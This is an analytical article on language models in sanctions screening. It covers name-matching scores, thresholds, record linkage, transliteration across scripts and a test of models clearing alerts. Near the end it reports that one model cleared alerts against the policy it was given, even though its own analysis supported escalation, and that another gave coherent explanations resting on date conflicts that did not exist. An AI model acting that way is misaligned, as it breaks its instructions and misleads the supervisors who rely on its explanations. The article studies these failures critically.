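Allen and Hatfield left personal names out of the study because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic spellings of them, which they considered beyond its scope. Those spellings are much of the problem for a bank that screens individuals. The names and addresses in the study come from only ten countries, including the United States, France, Germany and New Zealand. All ten use the Roman alphabet, and the researchers chose them partly because they could check the output themselves. They note that the languages most represented on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

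Names from those languages vary in different ways. "Abd al-Rahman" and "Abdurrahman" are the same Arabic name, but they score only 75 after cleaning, and a list of abbreviations does not help. The Chinese surname Zhang is often spelled Cheung in Hong Kong, and the two spellings score 50. "Li Wei" and "Li Mei" are different names but score 83. A language model's training data probably includes many of these spellings, so the model may handle them well. Cleaning would help fuzzy methods much less than it did on the names tested. The models' lead could therefore be larger or smaller on these names, and the 92% and 11% figures don't show which.

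The way GPT-4o wrote the variants may also have favoured the models. The printed samples are tidy English abbreviations and small letter changes, and the prompt's own examples are similar ("Int'l" for "International"). Another language model is likely to recognise such patterns, which differ from the mistakes a clerk makes when copying a Persian company's name from a stamped invoice.

The test labels NVC International as a different firm, so a model that gives it a low score gets credit for avoiding a false alert. But a typing error, or a listed firm that deliberately changed one letter, could produce the same name, and nobody can tell the difference from the name alone. Some of the 92% may therefore come from dismissing small differences that a cautious bank would want to check.

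Finally, the study compared pairs instead of searching a full list, where true matches are far rarer. A method that wrongly matched one in a thousand non-matching pairs would make one or two errors in this test, but would raise about seven false alerts for every customer compared with a list of 7,000. Banks normally narrow the list first, as Allen and Hatfield say, but the remaining pairs are harder to judge than the study's mix. Many involve people who share a name with a listed person, and even a perfect name scorer would give those pairs a score of 100.

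### Saving time with a cascade

To reduce the cost, Allen and Hatfield proposed a cascade, in which cheap methods settle the easy pairs and the language model scores the rest. It has four steps:

1. If the two strings are identical, the score is 100.
2. Otherwise the program calculates the weighted ratio. Below 45, the final score is 0.
3. Above 98, the final score is 100.
4. Between these bounds, the language model gives the score.

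This cut the larger models' average time for 400 pairs by 45%, from 180 seconds to 99. The fastest of them took 49 seconds. Accuracy barely changed.

The saving probably depends on the mix of pairs. If the 400 pairs had the same mix as the main test, a quarter were exact copies and a quarter were unrelated. The cascade could classify nearly all of those without the model, which would explain a saving of about half. In a bank, almost all possible pairs are unrelated, so the saving should be much greater.

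The lower bound can cause the system to miss true matches. A true match that scores 44 on the fuzzy measure gets a final score of 0 and never reaches the language model, so the weaker method determines which cases the better one checks. The clearest example is a name in another script. "Юсуф Караман" is Yusuf Karaman in Cyrillic, and the only character the two versions share is the space. A model that reads Russian would probably recognise the name, but the cascade would reject it at the second step.

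The finding that the cascade loses no accuracy is weak evidence about such cases. The study included no names from these scripts, and Allen and Hatfield chose the bounds of 45 and 98 using results from the same data they then tested them on. Huyut's candidate search, which is based on fuzzy matching, has the same weakness with a much higher cut-off. At a threshold of 85, it found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic-origin names had been respelled in Turkish for the test.

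A bank can check the lower bound with little effort. It can collect true pairs of the hardest kinds it expects, run only the fuzzy step on them and count how many score below the bound. If many do, it can lower the bound for those names or add another way for pairs to reach the model, such as an embedding search.

### Choosing a threshold

In 2014, OFAC declined to recommend a threshold for its own search tool, saying that the facts of each search differ and that users must decide based on their own assessment of risk. Vendors such as OpenSanctions do suggest thresholds. OpenSanctions sets a default of 0.7 for its main matching method and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for firms with little tolerance for false alerts. It suggests 0.5 for one of its older methods because that method produces lower scores.

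A sensible way to choose a threshold is to test it on pairs of names the bank knows match, including difficult spellings, and on a large sample of its ordinary customers. The bank measures recall at each threshold on the matching pairs and counts alerts on the ordinary customers. It can then compare the extra matches found at a lower threshold with the extra review required. In an invented example, lowering the threshold from 85 to 80 raises recall by three percentage points and adds 5,000 alerts. If the bank has ten listed customers, it finds 0.3 more of them on average. At ten minutes per alert, the extra review takes about 830 hours, or roughly 2,800 hours for each additional listed customer. A bank may well consider that worthwhile, but it should work out the figure before deciding.

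Small differences in score can decide a case. In a pilot with 350 made-up records, Kim and Yang raised the threshold of one experimental program from 85 to 90, and the share of correct decisions rose from 39% to 57%. But the program, which had found every listed party at 85, now missed one, Roshan Shirkat, whose name scored 89.79. Kim and Yang used the midpoint, 87.5, in the main experiment.

A single threshold is also stricter on short names than on long ones. At 85, a 14-character name can differ by two edits and still raise an alert, but a six-character name has to match exactly, because one edit lowers its score to 83. Chinese and Korean names in Latin letters are often that short. It therefore makes sense to measure recall separately by name length and language of origin, and to set separate thresholds where the results differ. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues,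 2026) found that the best threshold for a language model's score can also shift when the names are written in another script.

A threshold is valid only for the software version on which the bank tested it. When OFAC added a new algorithm to its search tool in January 2021, it advised users to repeat their earlier tests (*What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*, 2021). OpenSanctions lets customers use its "best" method, which can change over time, or stay on a named one. A bank that has tuned its threshold carefully should stay on a named method.

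### When scores bunch at 0 and 100

Choosing a threshold looks easier with language models than it is. In Allen and Hatfield's test, the models mostly scored similar names of different firms from 0 to 10 and variants of the same firm's name from 90 to 100. Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 therefore changed their results very little, but it made the fuzzy methods miss many true matches. Allen and Hatfield conclude that a bank using a language model could probably set a very high threshold without much effect on detection.

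That is reasonable on their data, because most of the scores were right. But if changing the threshold makes little difference, that only means few scores lie in the middle. A model that gave every respelled Arabic name a 0 would be just as insensitive to the threshold, and it would miss all of those names.

Bunching also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a fuzzy method scores a true match at 78. A bank with a threshold of 80 would miss it, but could catch it by lowering the threshold to 75 and reviewing the extra alerts. If a language model scores the same pair at 5, the bank would have to lower the threshold to 5, which would also flag a large share of the non-matches.

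The study's prompt asked the model for its confidence, but research on question answering gives some reason to distrust such scores. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small model rate its own answers. It used only eight different scores over 10,705 answers, and these were barely better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The scores still looked well calibrated on average, because a model can achieve that by always giving a score close to its overall success rate. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state separated right from wrong answers much better.

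Larger models have related problems. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task. Models without a reasoning step gave confidence scores that were multiples of five 91% of the time, against 61% for the newer reasoning models, which may therefore give finer scores.

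A bank that wants an adjustable threshold could train a small classifier on name pairs with known answers, using the fuzzy-matching score and the language model's score as inputs. It should hold out some true matches for each kind of name from the training data and count how many the language model scores near zero, because lowering the threshold will not recover them.

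## Matching whole records and names in other scripts

Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are both called Khalid Mehmood. Because their names are identical, a name score cannot separate them, but other details in their records can. One has an address in Lahore and a father called Muhammad Khan. The other has an address in Attock and a father called Haji Muhammad. Their national identity numbers also differ. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule-based program for comparing whole records still gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1.

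That program weighs 18 features of a pair of records, including name similarity, dates, identity numbers and country, to estimate the probability that both describe the same person. Here, agreement on name and country evidently outweighed the other features.

### What the rest of the record adds

The identity numbers are the best evidence in this case. Pakistan gives each citizen one national identity number for life, so two different numbers mean two different people unless someone copied one wrongly. Different passport numbers would be much weaker evidence, because a renewed passport usually has a new number. The fathers' names are weaker evidence than they look. Haji is a title for a man who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca, so Haji Muhammad and Muhammad Khan could conceivably be the same man.

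Software usually weighs such evidence with a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, as Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, explains. For each field, let m be the probability that it agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Then:

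- if the field agrees, multiply the odds of a match by m/u
- if it disagrees, multiply them by (1 − m)/(1 − u)

Suppose a bank has 500 customers called Khalid Mehmood and one of them is a listed man. From the name alone, each customer has a 0.2% chance of being him. Suppose also that the bank's date of birth agrees with the list's for 95% of true matches and differs because of errors for the rest, and that customers' dates of birth are spread evenly over 50 years. If the list gives only a year and the customer's year agrees, the chance rises to about 9%. If the full date agrees, it rises to about 97%. If the full date disagrees, it falls to about one in 10,000.

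These figures depend on how accurate the dates are. If one true match in five had a date error, a disagreement between dates would count only a quarter as much against a match. Where clerks enter 1 January for people who know only their year of birth, two records that share that date agree on little more than the year.

Comparing other fields can also catch a true match that a name score would miss. Dasanaike notes that Robert and Roberta score 0.97 on Jaro-Winkler similarity, while Robert and Bob score 0.50. A shared identity number would show that Robert and Bob are the same person despite the low score.

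Payment messages often lack these fields. When they are missing from a payment to a Khalid Mehmood in Pakistan, the most any matcher can do is flag the payment and request more information.

Language models use the extra evidence well when given it. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on pairs of names from historical sources on the Mongol world. In five of the pairs, two different people had exactly the same name, such as Oghul Qaimish. From the names alone, the models got none of the 25 answers on these pairs right. When they were also given dates, family ties, offices and places from the sources, they got 24 right and declined to answer the other.

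Chen and Zhang counted "ambiguous" as a wrong answer, which makes the first result look worse than it is. "Ambiguous" is the sensible answer when two names are identical and there is no other information, and in a bank it would mean escalating the alert. It is more worrying that the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, correctly separated ten pairs when given only the descriptions, but wrongly merged them when given the names as well. A strong name match can apparently lead a weak model to discount evidence that it would otherwise use.

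OpenSanctions gives two examples from its own database, where one model now recommends whether to merge two records and a second checks for reasons to reject the recommendation. In the first example, two records, each for a Chinese politician, had the same name in Chinese characters, month of birth and ethnicity, and the first model recommended merging them. The second model flagged that one man represented Ningxia in the National People's Congress and the other Gansu. Each province elects its own delegates, so the pair went to a person for review. In the second example, two Austrian records of substitute councillors had a conventional similarity score of 0.97, which favoured merging them. The model kept them separate because one councillor was from Schlins and the other from Schruns, which are different villages.

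The same models have also treated two jobs held at different times by one person, such as minister of defence and later prime minister, as a contradiction.

### A benchmark of 755,540 pairs

OpenSanctions has to decide many such cases because it merges lists from many governments into one database. Its *How we deduplicate companies and people across data sources* (2021) describes the original method. A search first found candidate pairs of records that shared parts of names, phone numbers or other details. An analyst then compared the two records and judged whether they matched, sometimes after researching them further online.

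Smith and colleagues turned the accumulated decisions into a public benchmark of 755,540 pairs from 293 sources in 31 countries. About 77% of the pairs are matches. They tested language models on samples of up to 10,000 pairs and compared them with the rule-based program that had scored the two Khalid Mehmoods. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

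F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. GPT-4o has a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 99.1%, so its F1 is 98.95%. The rule has a slightly higher recall, 99.4%, but a precision of only 84.5%, so its F1 is 91.3%.

The same formula can be written with counts of correct matches (TP), false matches (FP) and missed matches (FN):

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 gives a missed match and a false match the same weight. Because banks don't weigh these errors equally, they should look at each one separately. The last column of the table is calculated from the published results.

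| Method | F1 | Recall | Missed per 1,000 true matches | Share of different pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 91.3% | 99.4% | 6 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 98.95% | 99.1% | 9 | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 98.7% | 13 | 5% |
| DeepSeek 14B, first prompt | 97.8% | 99.3% | 7 | 12% |
| DeepSeek 14B, optimised prompt | 98.2% | 97.9% | 21 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 92.1% | 80 | 3% |

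Claude Opus 4.5 has a better F1 than the rule but misses almost 14 times as many true matches. The bank in the earlier example has a screen that flags 9.5 listed customers and 20,000 others. If the benchmark's error rates carried over, GPT-4o would keep 9.4 of the listed customers and Opus 8.7. Opus would leave roughly 250 fewer false alerts, saving about 42 hours of review, but few banks would knowingly accept the additional missed matches in exchange.

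Tuning a system to raise F1 can also make it miss more true matches. DeepSeek 14B is a small open model that a bank can run on its own machines. When Smith and colleagues used software to optimise its prompt, F1 rose by half a point, but the share of true matches it missed roughly tripled. The score improved because false matches fell by even more. A bank would do better to set the highest miss rate it can accept, then choose the method within that limit that produces the fewest false alerts.

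The rule is also a weak baseline. Smith and colleagues set its cut-off very low, at 0.15, so it caught nearly all the true matches but also wrongly accepted 62% of the non-matching pairs. A program that labelled every pair a match would have an F1 of 87% on this benchmark. OpenSanctions later deprecated the rule and has recommended a successor since December 2025.

### What the mostly positive sample hides

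GPT-4o's precision of 98.8% comes from a sample in which most pairs are matches. On the bank's 9.5 true and 20,000 false alerts, its precision would be about 1%. Recall does not depend on the proportion of matches, but it does depend on how hard the true matches are to recognize.

Many of the true matches are probably easy, because the search that proposed the pairs favoured likely matches, as Smith and colleagues note. Two entries that share a passport number, for example, need little judgment. If, for illustration, 40% of the true matches were this easy and every model got them right, GPT-4o's miss rate on the other 60% would be about 1.5%, compared with 0.9% overall, and Opus's would be about 13%, compared with 8%. The cases that reach a reviewer are probably more like the harder group.

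Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The analysts worked with incomplete evidence, and Smith and colleagues describe the labels as expert judgments, not definitive truth. Wrong labels matter most near the top of the table, where a few could account for a half-point difference. They are unlikely to explain much of Opus's result, because Opus disagreed with 8% of the labels, while GPT-4o disagreed with only 0.9% of the same set.

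The records also differ from a bank's because both sides of a pair come from public lists and databases, where an entry can have dozens of aliases, addresses and identifiers. A customer file has fewer fields in common with a list entry. The first prompt required the models to answer "same" unless they found explicit proof of a difference. A model that followed this instruction would match every namesake if it had only a customer's name and country.

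The newest models in the benchmark, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. Current models may not do better, because general ability did not predict recall here. GPT-4o is much older but missed fewer matches than both. The figure for GPT-5.2 Pro is also imprecise, because it comes from only 800 pairs and about eight missed matches. A bank therefore has to test the particular model and prompt it plans to use.

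### Small differences mistaken for conflicts

The language models mostly missed matches when the names were in different scripts, or when a date or identity number differed slightly, perhaps by a single digit, and the model treated the difference as proof that the records described two people. Smith and colleagues think they may have encouraged the second kind of miss by telling the models, in the prompt, to look for contradictions.

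Two records of the same person can show different birth dates because a clerk mistyped a digit or swapped the day and month. Converting dates between calendars can also introduce errors. An Islamic year overlaps two Western years, so a birth year converted without the month can be wrong by one. The simplest form of the Fellegi–Sunter method counts a date that is one day off as a disagreement, just like a date that is 30 years off. A better version adds a third category for near matches, with its own probabilities.

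Some newer models still wrongly report date conflicts. In Huyut's November 2026 test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported one for 18 of the 21 listed customers it wrongly cleared, although their dates matched or differed only slightly. Ordinary code can classify the difference between two dates more reliably, so it makes sense to give the model the code's result along with the dates.

### Why a change of script loses information

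Transliteration, which means writing a name from one script in the letters of another, often adds or removes information. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) explains that Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowels unwritten. The Arabic letters for m, h, m and d can therefore become Mohammed, Muhammad or Mehmed, depending on who fills in the vowels. Chinese names can lose information instead. Several surnames with different characters all become "Li" in Latin letters, and no program can then tell from the surname alone which one was meant.

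One remedy is a dictionary of names. OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025) describes a successor to the rule in the benchmark. The new program uses a dictionary of 161,000 given and family names with 1.16 million spellings in total. The entry for Abd al-Karim includes "Abdul Karim", the Turkish "Abdülkerim" and forms in Arabic, Cyrillic, Hebrew, Bengali, Japanese and Chinese script. If part of a customer's name and part of a listed name are in the same entry, the program treats them as equivalent without comparing their letters. It can then compare the remaining parts more strictly. It also compares first names only with first names, if the bank supplies the parts separately.

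A dictionary always gives the same result and is easy to explain to a regulator, but it cannot match a name or misspelling that nobody has entered. The announcement gives no measured error rates. OpenSanctions' documentation warns that fuzzy comparison between writing systems still produces more errors, and lists Arabic, Farsi, Burmese and the scripts of China, Japan, Korea and much of India.

### The same names in Latin and Devanagari

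Language models might do better, since they have presumably seen many of these names in several scripts. Gopal and colleagues tested this with 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Both names in a pair belonged to the same person, and each name had an established form in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The researchers asked models whether the two names referred to the same person, and changed only the script of the names from one version of the question to the next. They also asked about pairs of different people, usually with the same occupation.

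When the questions were in Marathi, the open model Qwen2.5-7B correctly matched 35.1% of the same-person pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 98% of the pairs of different people in both scripts. The gap was larger for 374 of the same people in Malayalam, a script from southern India. For them, the model matched 48.8% of the same-person pairs in Latin letters and 5.3% in Malayalam.

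Even the Latin figures look poor, largely because each pair joins a person's usual name to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. A model needs information about who Lady Gaga is to connect her with her birth name, because comparing the spellings does not help. Sanctions lists normally include known aliases, so a bank's model needs less of this information. Changing the script also lowered accuracy for the 154 pairs whose Latin spellings were more than 80% alike, from 32.1% in Latin letters to 10.8% in Devanagari.

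The models were also small. Qwen2.5-7B has about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the two largest models in the study had 24 billion. One of these, Mistral-Small, fell from 40.1% to 14.3% with Marathi questions. The other, Sarvam-M, which its makers adapted to Indian languages, fell only from 87.6% to 82.7% with English questions and still rejected about 97% of the different people. The leading commercial models are far larger and would probably do better, at least for well-known people. But many banks cannot send customer data to an outside service, and the models they can run themselves are small open ones.

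Gopal and colleagues tried five schemes for automatically converting the names to Latin letters, and none reliably improved Qwen's answers. The schemes reproduced the usual Latin spelling for at most 4.5% of the names. Substituting the usual spelling brought accuracy back to the level for names in Latin script. A customer's passport shows the Latin spelling that the issuing country chose, so a bank should store that spelling beside the original-script name instead of generating its own.

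Another option is to train a model on local names. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) trained a model on Indian identity records, first to recognise the parts of a name and then to decide whether two names match. Huyut notes that the data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how well the model works.

### Moving the cut-off

Much of Qwen's loss in Devanagari came from its threshold for answering "yes". The model gives each possible answer a score, and it answers "yes" if that score is higher than the one for "no". In Devanagari and Malayalam, pairs that belonged to the same person still usually scored higher than pairs that did not. For Malayalam, a randomly chosen matching pair scored higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair about 92.5% of the time. But nearly all the matching pairs scored below the threshold for "yes".

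Gopal and colleagues therefore added a constant to the yes score, choosing its size on one set of pairs and testing it on 120 others. With Marathi questions and names in Devanagari, Qwen then recognised 80.8% of same-person pairs, up from 5.8%, but it also wrongly matched 5.0% of pairs of different people, up from 0.8%. Over 20,000 pairs of different people, that would be about 1,000 false matches instead of 160. For most banks the change would still be worthwhile, since the original setting missed about 94% of true matches.

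To make this correction, a bank needs a separate cut-off for each script and access to the model's raw scores, which is always possible with an open model but not with every commercial service. Gopal and colleagues applied a similar correction inside the model to names in both scripts. The correction raised accuracy for the Latin names too, and the gap between the scripts widened slightly when the questions were in Marathi.

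### The ceiling set by candidate search

All these results assume that the model receives the right pair, but the candidate search may never propose it. The recall of the whole system is therefore a product:

system recall = share of true matches that the search proposes × share of those that the matcher accepts

The second factor cannot exceed 100%, so the system's recall cannot exceed the search's. For listed people whose Arabic-origin names Huyut respelled in Turkish, adding embeddings raised the search's recall from 69% to 74%. A matcher with GPT-4o's benchmark recall, placed after that search, would find 73% of them, and a perfect matcher would find less than one percentage point more.

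The benchmark measures only the second factor. Its pairs came from a candidate search, so true matches that the search missed aren't in the data and don't affect any model's score. Smith and colleagues conclude that comparing pairs is no longer the main bottleneck and that research should turn to the rest of the process, including the search. That seems right for records like theirs, but one leading model missed 8% of true matches, which suggests that comparison isn't solved for every model and prompt.

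*Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) stresses that lowering the matcher's threshold cannot recover a pair that the search never proposed. The usual remedy is to run several different searches and combine their results, which helps more when the searches miss different pairs. In one of the paper's tests, on music records, a single search missed 67 true pairs, and combining two differently built searches recovered 11 of them. On another dataset, a search by identifiers found seven pairs that the combination had missed. Gupta's seven searches for parent companies with unrelated names did much worse, because the records contained almost nothing to match on.

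Combining an embedding search with a search for shared sequences of letters is a promising way to match names in several scripts. The first can link a Cyrillic name to its Latin form, and the second tolerates typing errors. Dasanaike built such a system for social scientists. Each search returns its 30 best candidates, so the slower scoring step has at most 60 to compare. Linking 1,000 records to a list of a million took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a nightly check of new customers but not for instant payments.

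Common names create a less obvious risk. To limit computing costs, a search usually keeps only a fixed number of candidates, and Huyut's fuzzy search kept at most five per customer. This limit did no harm in the test, where the search found every listed person whose name matched exactly. But suppose a list contains eight men called Khalid Mehmood, and one of them is a customer. All eight names score 100, so if the search keeps five at random, it drops the right man three times in eight. The matcher then compares the customer with five other men, correctly finds that their identity numbers differ from his, and clears the customer. The search should either keep every exact match or use dates and identity numbers to rank ties.

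A bank can check for this problem by recording where the right entry ranks for each planted test case, before any limit on the number of candidates applies. If the entry sometimes ranks 12th, keeping 20 candidates instead of five will recover it but will require some extra comparisons. If it doesn't appear at all, the bank needs another kind of search.

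## Clearing alerts with a language model

When a name triggers an alert, a level-1 reviewer follows a written policy to decide whether to clear or escalate the alert. Huyut's study appears to be the first public test of language models in this role that requires them to follow a fixed policy and counts both wrongly cleared and wrongly escalated alerts.

### What the policy requires

The policy requires firm evidence that two records describe different people before an alert is cleared. A reviewer who instead asks whether they probably describe the same person will clear too many alerts. For example, a customer called Khalid Mehmood is probably not the listed man, because the name is common, but the reviewer cannot clear the alert without firm evidence that he is someone else.

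OFAC revised its guidance on clearing alerts in September 2026. The new version recommends comparing every detail of the list entry with what the firm knows about the customer, and collecting documents such as a birth certificate if that is not enough. The firm may go ahead if it can "reasonably determine the match is not valid". The previous version had firmer rules. For example, it normally treated a match on surname alone as invalid, and it told firms that found several similarities to phone a hotline. OFAC no longer confirms matches for firms, and it expects them to record the steps they took and the information they relied on.

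The British government's *UK financial sanctions general guidance* distinguishes a name match from a target match, where the customer is the listed party. A firm that is satisfied the customer is someone else does not need to do anything further.

Huyut's policy is stricter on one point. OFAC lists a different nationality as one sign of a false match, but the policy does not let a reviewer clear an alert for that reason alone. This seems wise, since a person can hold two passports.

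### Machine learning before language models

Banks could filter out false alerts before language models. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier trained on a year of money-laundering alerts from a real bank, covering about half a million transfers. Fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts were suspicious. The classifier used each account's payment history and its links to other accounts, and it removed 80% of the false alerts while keeping over 90% of the true ones.

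The researchers chose the 80% in advance and measured how many true alerts were kept. Losing almost one in ten may be tolerable for money laundering, where suspicion is a matter of degree, but it would be a poor result for sanctions, where each missed alert can be a breach. The classifier was also trained on investigators' past reports, so it could not learn to find cases that they had habitually overlooked. A language model can instead apply a written policy without needing past decisions to learn from.

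### How Huyut set up the test

Huyut generated 12,200 fictitious customers to screen against the 7,103 entries from the British and EU lists. Of the customers, 1,200 were listed people, 200 for each of six ways of writing the name. Half of these 1,200 had a date of birth that matched the list, and the other half were meant to have a minor discrepancy that the policy allows, such as a swapped day and month.

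The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some shared a listed person's name but were born at least five years earlier or later. Others had a listed person's date of birth and a similar family name. The rest were a general population with common Turkish names or names made by recombining those on the lists.

The fuzzy search raised 5,823 alerts. Adding the embedding search brought the total to 7,383. Three open models of moderate size reviewed each alert separately: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B. They ran on a service in Türkiye with reasoning switched off. Huyut chose open models because Turkish banks must keep their main systems in the country and can send personal data abroad only under strict conditions.

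Each model had to classify the name as the same, a variant or different, and the date of birth as matching, slightly different or conflicting. It then gave a decision and a reason. A customer with several alerts was escalated if any one of the alerts was.

Huyut compared the models with three simple rules. The first escalated every alert, and the second escalated only customers whose date of birth matched exactly. The third, the policy rule, cleared an alert if the dates conflicted under the policy, and otherwise escalated it if the fuzzy name score was at least 85. With the fuzzy search alone, every alert scored at least 85, so the policy rule in effect used only the dates.

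### Less work, and about 2% of listed customers cleared

The table gives the results for the fuzzy search alone. The last column covers the 1,117 listed customers who had raised an alert on their own entry.

| Method | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed customers wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 135.5 | 0 |
| Policy rule | 24.4 | 20 (1.8%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 21 (1.9%) |
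| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 25 (2.2%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 17 (1.5%) |

The rule that required an exact date cleared 49% of the listed customers because it didn't allow for the small discrepancies that the policy tolerates. It created as much work as the policy rule.

Gemma escalated 7 innocent customers, compared with 298 for the policy rule. The differences in workload between the models are large and clear, but the differences in missed matches rest on a handful of people, and the margins of error overlap. A bank could not conclude from this test that Gemma is the safest of the three.

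The reduction in escalations comes mainly from customers with a similar family name and the same date of birth. The policy rule escalated all of them, because a date rule cannot clear them and a fuzzy score cannot distinguish a respelled surname from a different one. The models could often identify the surnames as different.

But such customers are much rarer in a bank than in this test. If dates of birth are spread evenly over 50 years, an unrelated customer has about one chance in 18,000 of sharing a listed person's exact date. Where both records contain a full date, a date rule would clear nearly all the false alerts and leave little work for a model to save. Even in this test, the date rule removed 82% of the work. Models should be more useful where the list gives only a year of birth, or where a payment contains no date of birth. The test included no payments and no list entries without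 a date of birth, so it is a weak guide to how much work a model would save in those cases.

### A safety test that passed because of an error

Huyut wrote the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models, and recorded digital fingerprints of them that would reveal any later change. The main safety hypothesis was that no model would be much worse than the policy rule at catching listed customers.

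A test of this kind needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest extra harm the tester will accept in exchange for another benefit. Huyut set it at two percentage points. If the rule wrongly cleared 1% of listed customers, a model could wrongly clear up to 3% and still count as good enough. Because any sample involves some luck, the whole range of plausible differences has to lie below two points, not just the measured difference.

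All three models passed. Their measured results ranged from 0.3 points better than the rule to 0.4 points worse, and the worst plausible result was 1.7 points worse.

Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed 20 listed customers, which should have been impossible because it cleared only date conflicts and no listed customer was supposed to have one. The program that generated the customers had caused the error. It sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth to create a minor discrepancy, but if the new day was zero or above 28, it used the 18th instead. A listed person born on the 31st could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict.

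This affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had raised an alert. The rule cleared those 20, as the policy required, but the scoring counted them as misses. Without them, the rule's misses fall from 20 to zero, while DeepSeek still has 21, Gemma still has 17, and Qwen goes from 25 to 24. The plausible differences now reach 2.5 to 3.2 points, so none of the models passes.

The models therefore looked as safe as the rule only because the error made the rule look worse. They also escalated nearly all the affected customers, against the policy. DeepSeek escalated all 20, although its most common mistake elsewhere was finding date conflicts that did not exist.

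The pilot had contained two such customers, which gave the rule a miss rate of 1.8%, but Huyut did not investigate the misses at the time. Any bank that builds planted test cases can use the same safeguard by running a simple rule that should get them all right, and tracing every mistake the rule makes, before it tests a model.

Leaving these customers out is correct if the aim is to test whether the models follow the policy, but their files also expose a weakness in it. If a clerk mistyped a listed person's date of birth by 13 days, that person's file would look just like these. The rule would clear that person, while these models would probably catch them. The claim that the rule misses nobody therefore holds only if the dates in the file are roughly right. Nobody knows how common such mistyped files are.

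### Why the models cleared listed people

Each model failed differently. The table groups the wrongly cleared customers, excluding the 21 faulty ones, by the model's statements about their list entries.

| Model | Wrongly cleared | Reported a date conflict | Called the name different | Cleared against its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
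| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

DeepSeek's errors were mostly false date conflicts, like those of the models in Smith and colleagues' benchmark. It made these errors even though the policy it had just received lists small differences as acceptable. All three models classified the dates correctly in more than 98% of alerts, which is good for a language model, but a few lines of ordinary code would be more accurate.

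Gemma's typical mistake was to treat two versions of a name as different names when only the word order had changed or one contained a typing error. This tendency probably also explains why it cleared so many innocent customers with similar surnames. If so, a prompt that made it less likely to classify names as different would also reduce the number of innocent customers it clears.

Qwen's errors are the most troubling for supervisors. In 17 cases it assessed the name as a variant and the date as compatible, then cleared the alert even though the policy required sending it to an investigator. A supervisor who read only the explanation would find a sound analysis of the evidence and could easily approve the clearance. To notice the mistake, the supervisor would have to work out which decision the analysis supports and compare it with the model's decision.

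Checking only the explanation would fail for a different reason with the other two models. DeepSeek's decisions followed from its stated reasons, but some of those reasons, such as "the dates of birth conflict", were false. Because the explanation is coherent, a supervisor can find the error only by comparing the two dates. An explanation can help a reviewer find the relevant fields quickly, but the reviewer still has to check them.

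### More listed people disappear before the review

Huyut's largest losses of true matches came earlier, in the candidate search. The table shows the share of listed customers for whom the search raised an alert on the right entry.

| How the name was written | Fuzzy search | With embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as on the list | 100% | 100% |
| As a listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Arabic-origin name in Turkish spelling | 69% | 74% |
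| Cyrillic name in Turkish spelling | 90.5% | 96% |
| Words reordered or a part dropped | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| All | 93.1% | 94.9% |

The fuzzy search missed more than three times as many listed customers as any of the models, and 62 of the 83 it missed had Arabic-origin names. Embeddings helped more with Cyrillic names, probably because list entries often include the original spelling, which the embedding search could also compare.

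The totals depend on the test's equal mix of name types. If every listed customer used the exact spelling on the list, the search would miss nobody and the models would cause all the misses. With embeddings, the search missed 26% of the Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, while the models missed about 2% of the listed customers they reviewed. If only about 8% of a bank's listed customers had such names and the rest used exact spellings, the search and the models would cause equal losses. Above that share, the search would cause more.

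*New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence*, an account by the law firm BCLP, describes a British penalty case in which a bank's sanctions screen missed a listed person because of a variation in the name. The variation did match an entry on a list of politically exposed persons (holders of public office and people close to them) that the bank's parent company used. That match raised a separate alert, and a search of press reports then identified the listed person. The bank also lacked clear procedures for escalating a possible sanctions match, which the UK's sanctions enforcement office treated as making the breach worse.

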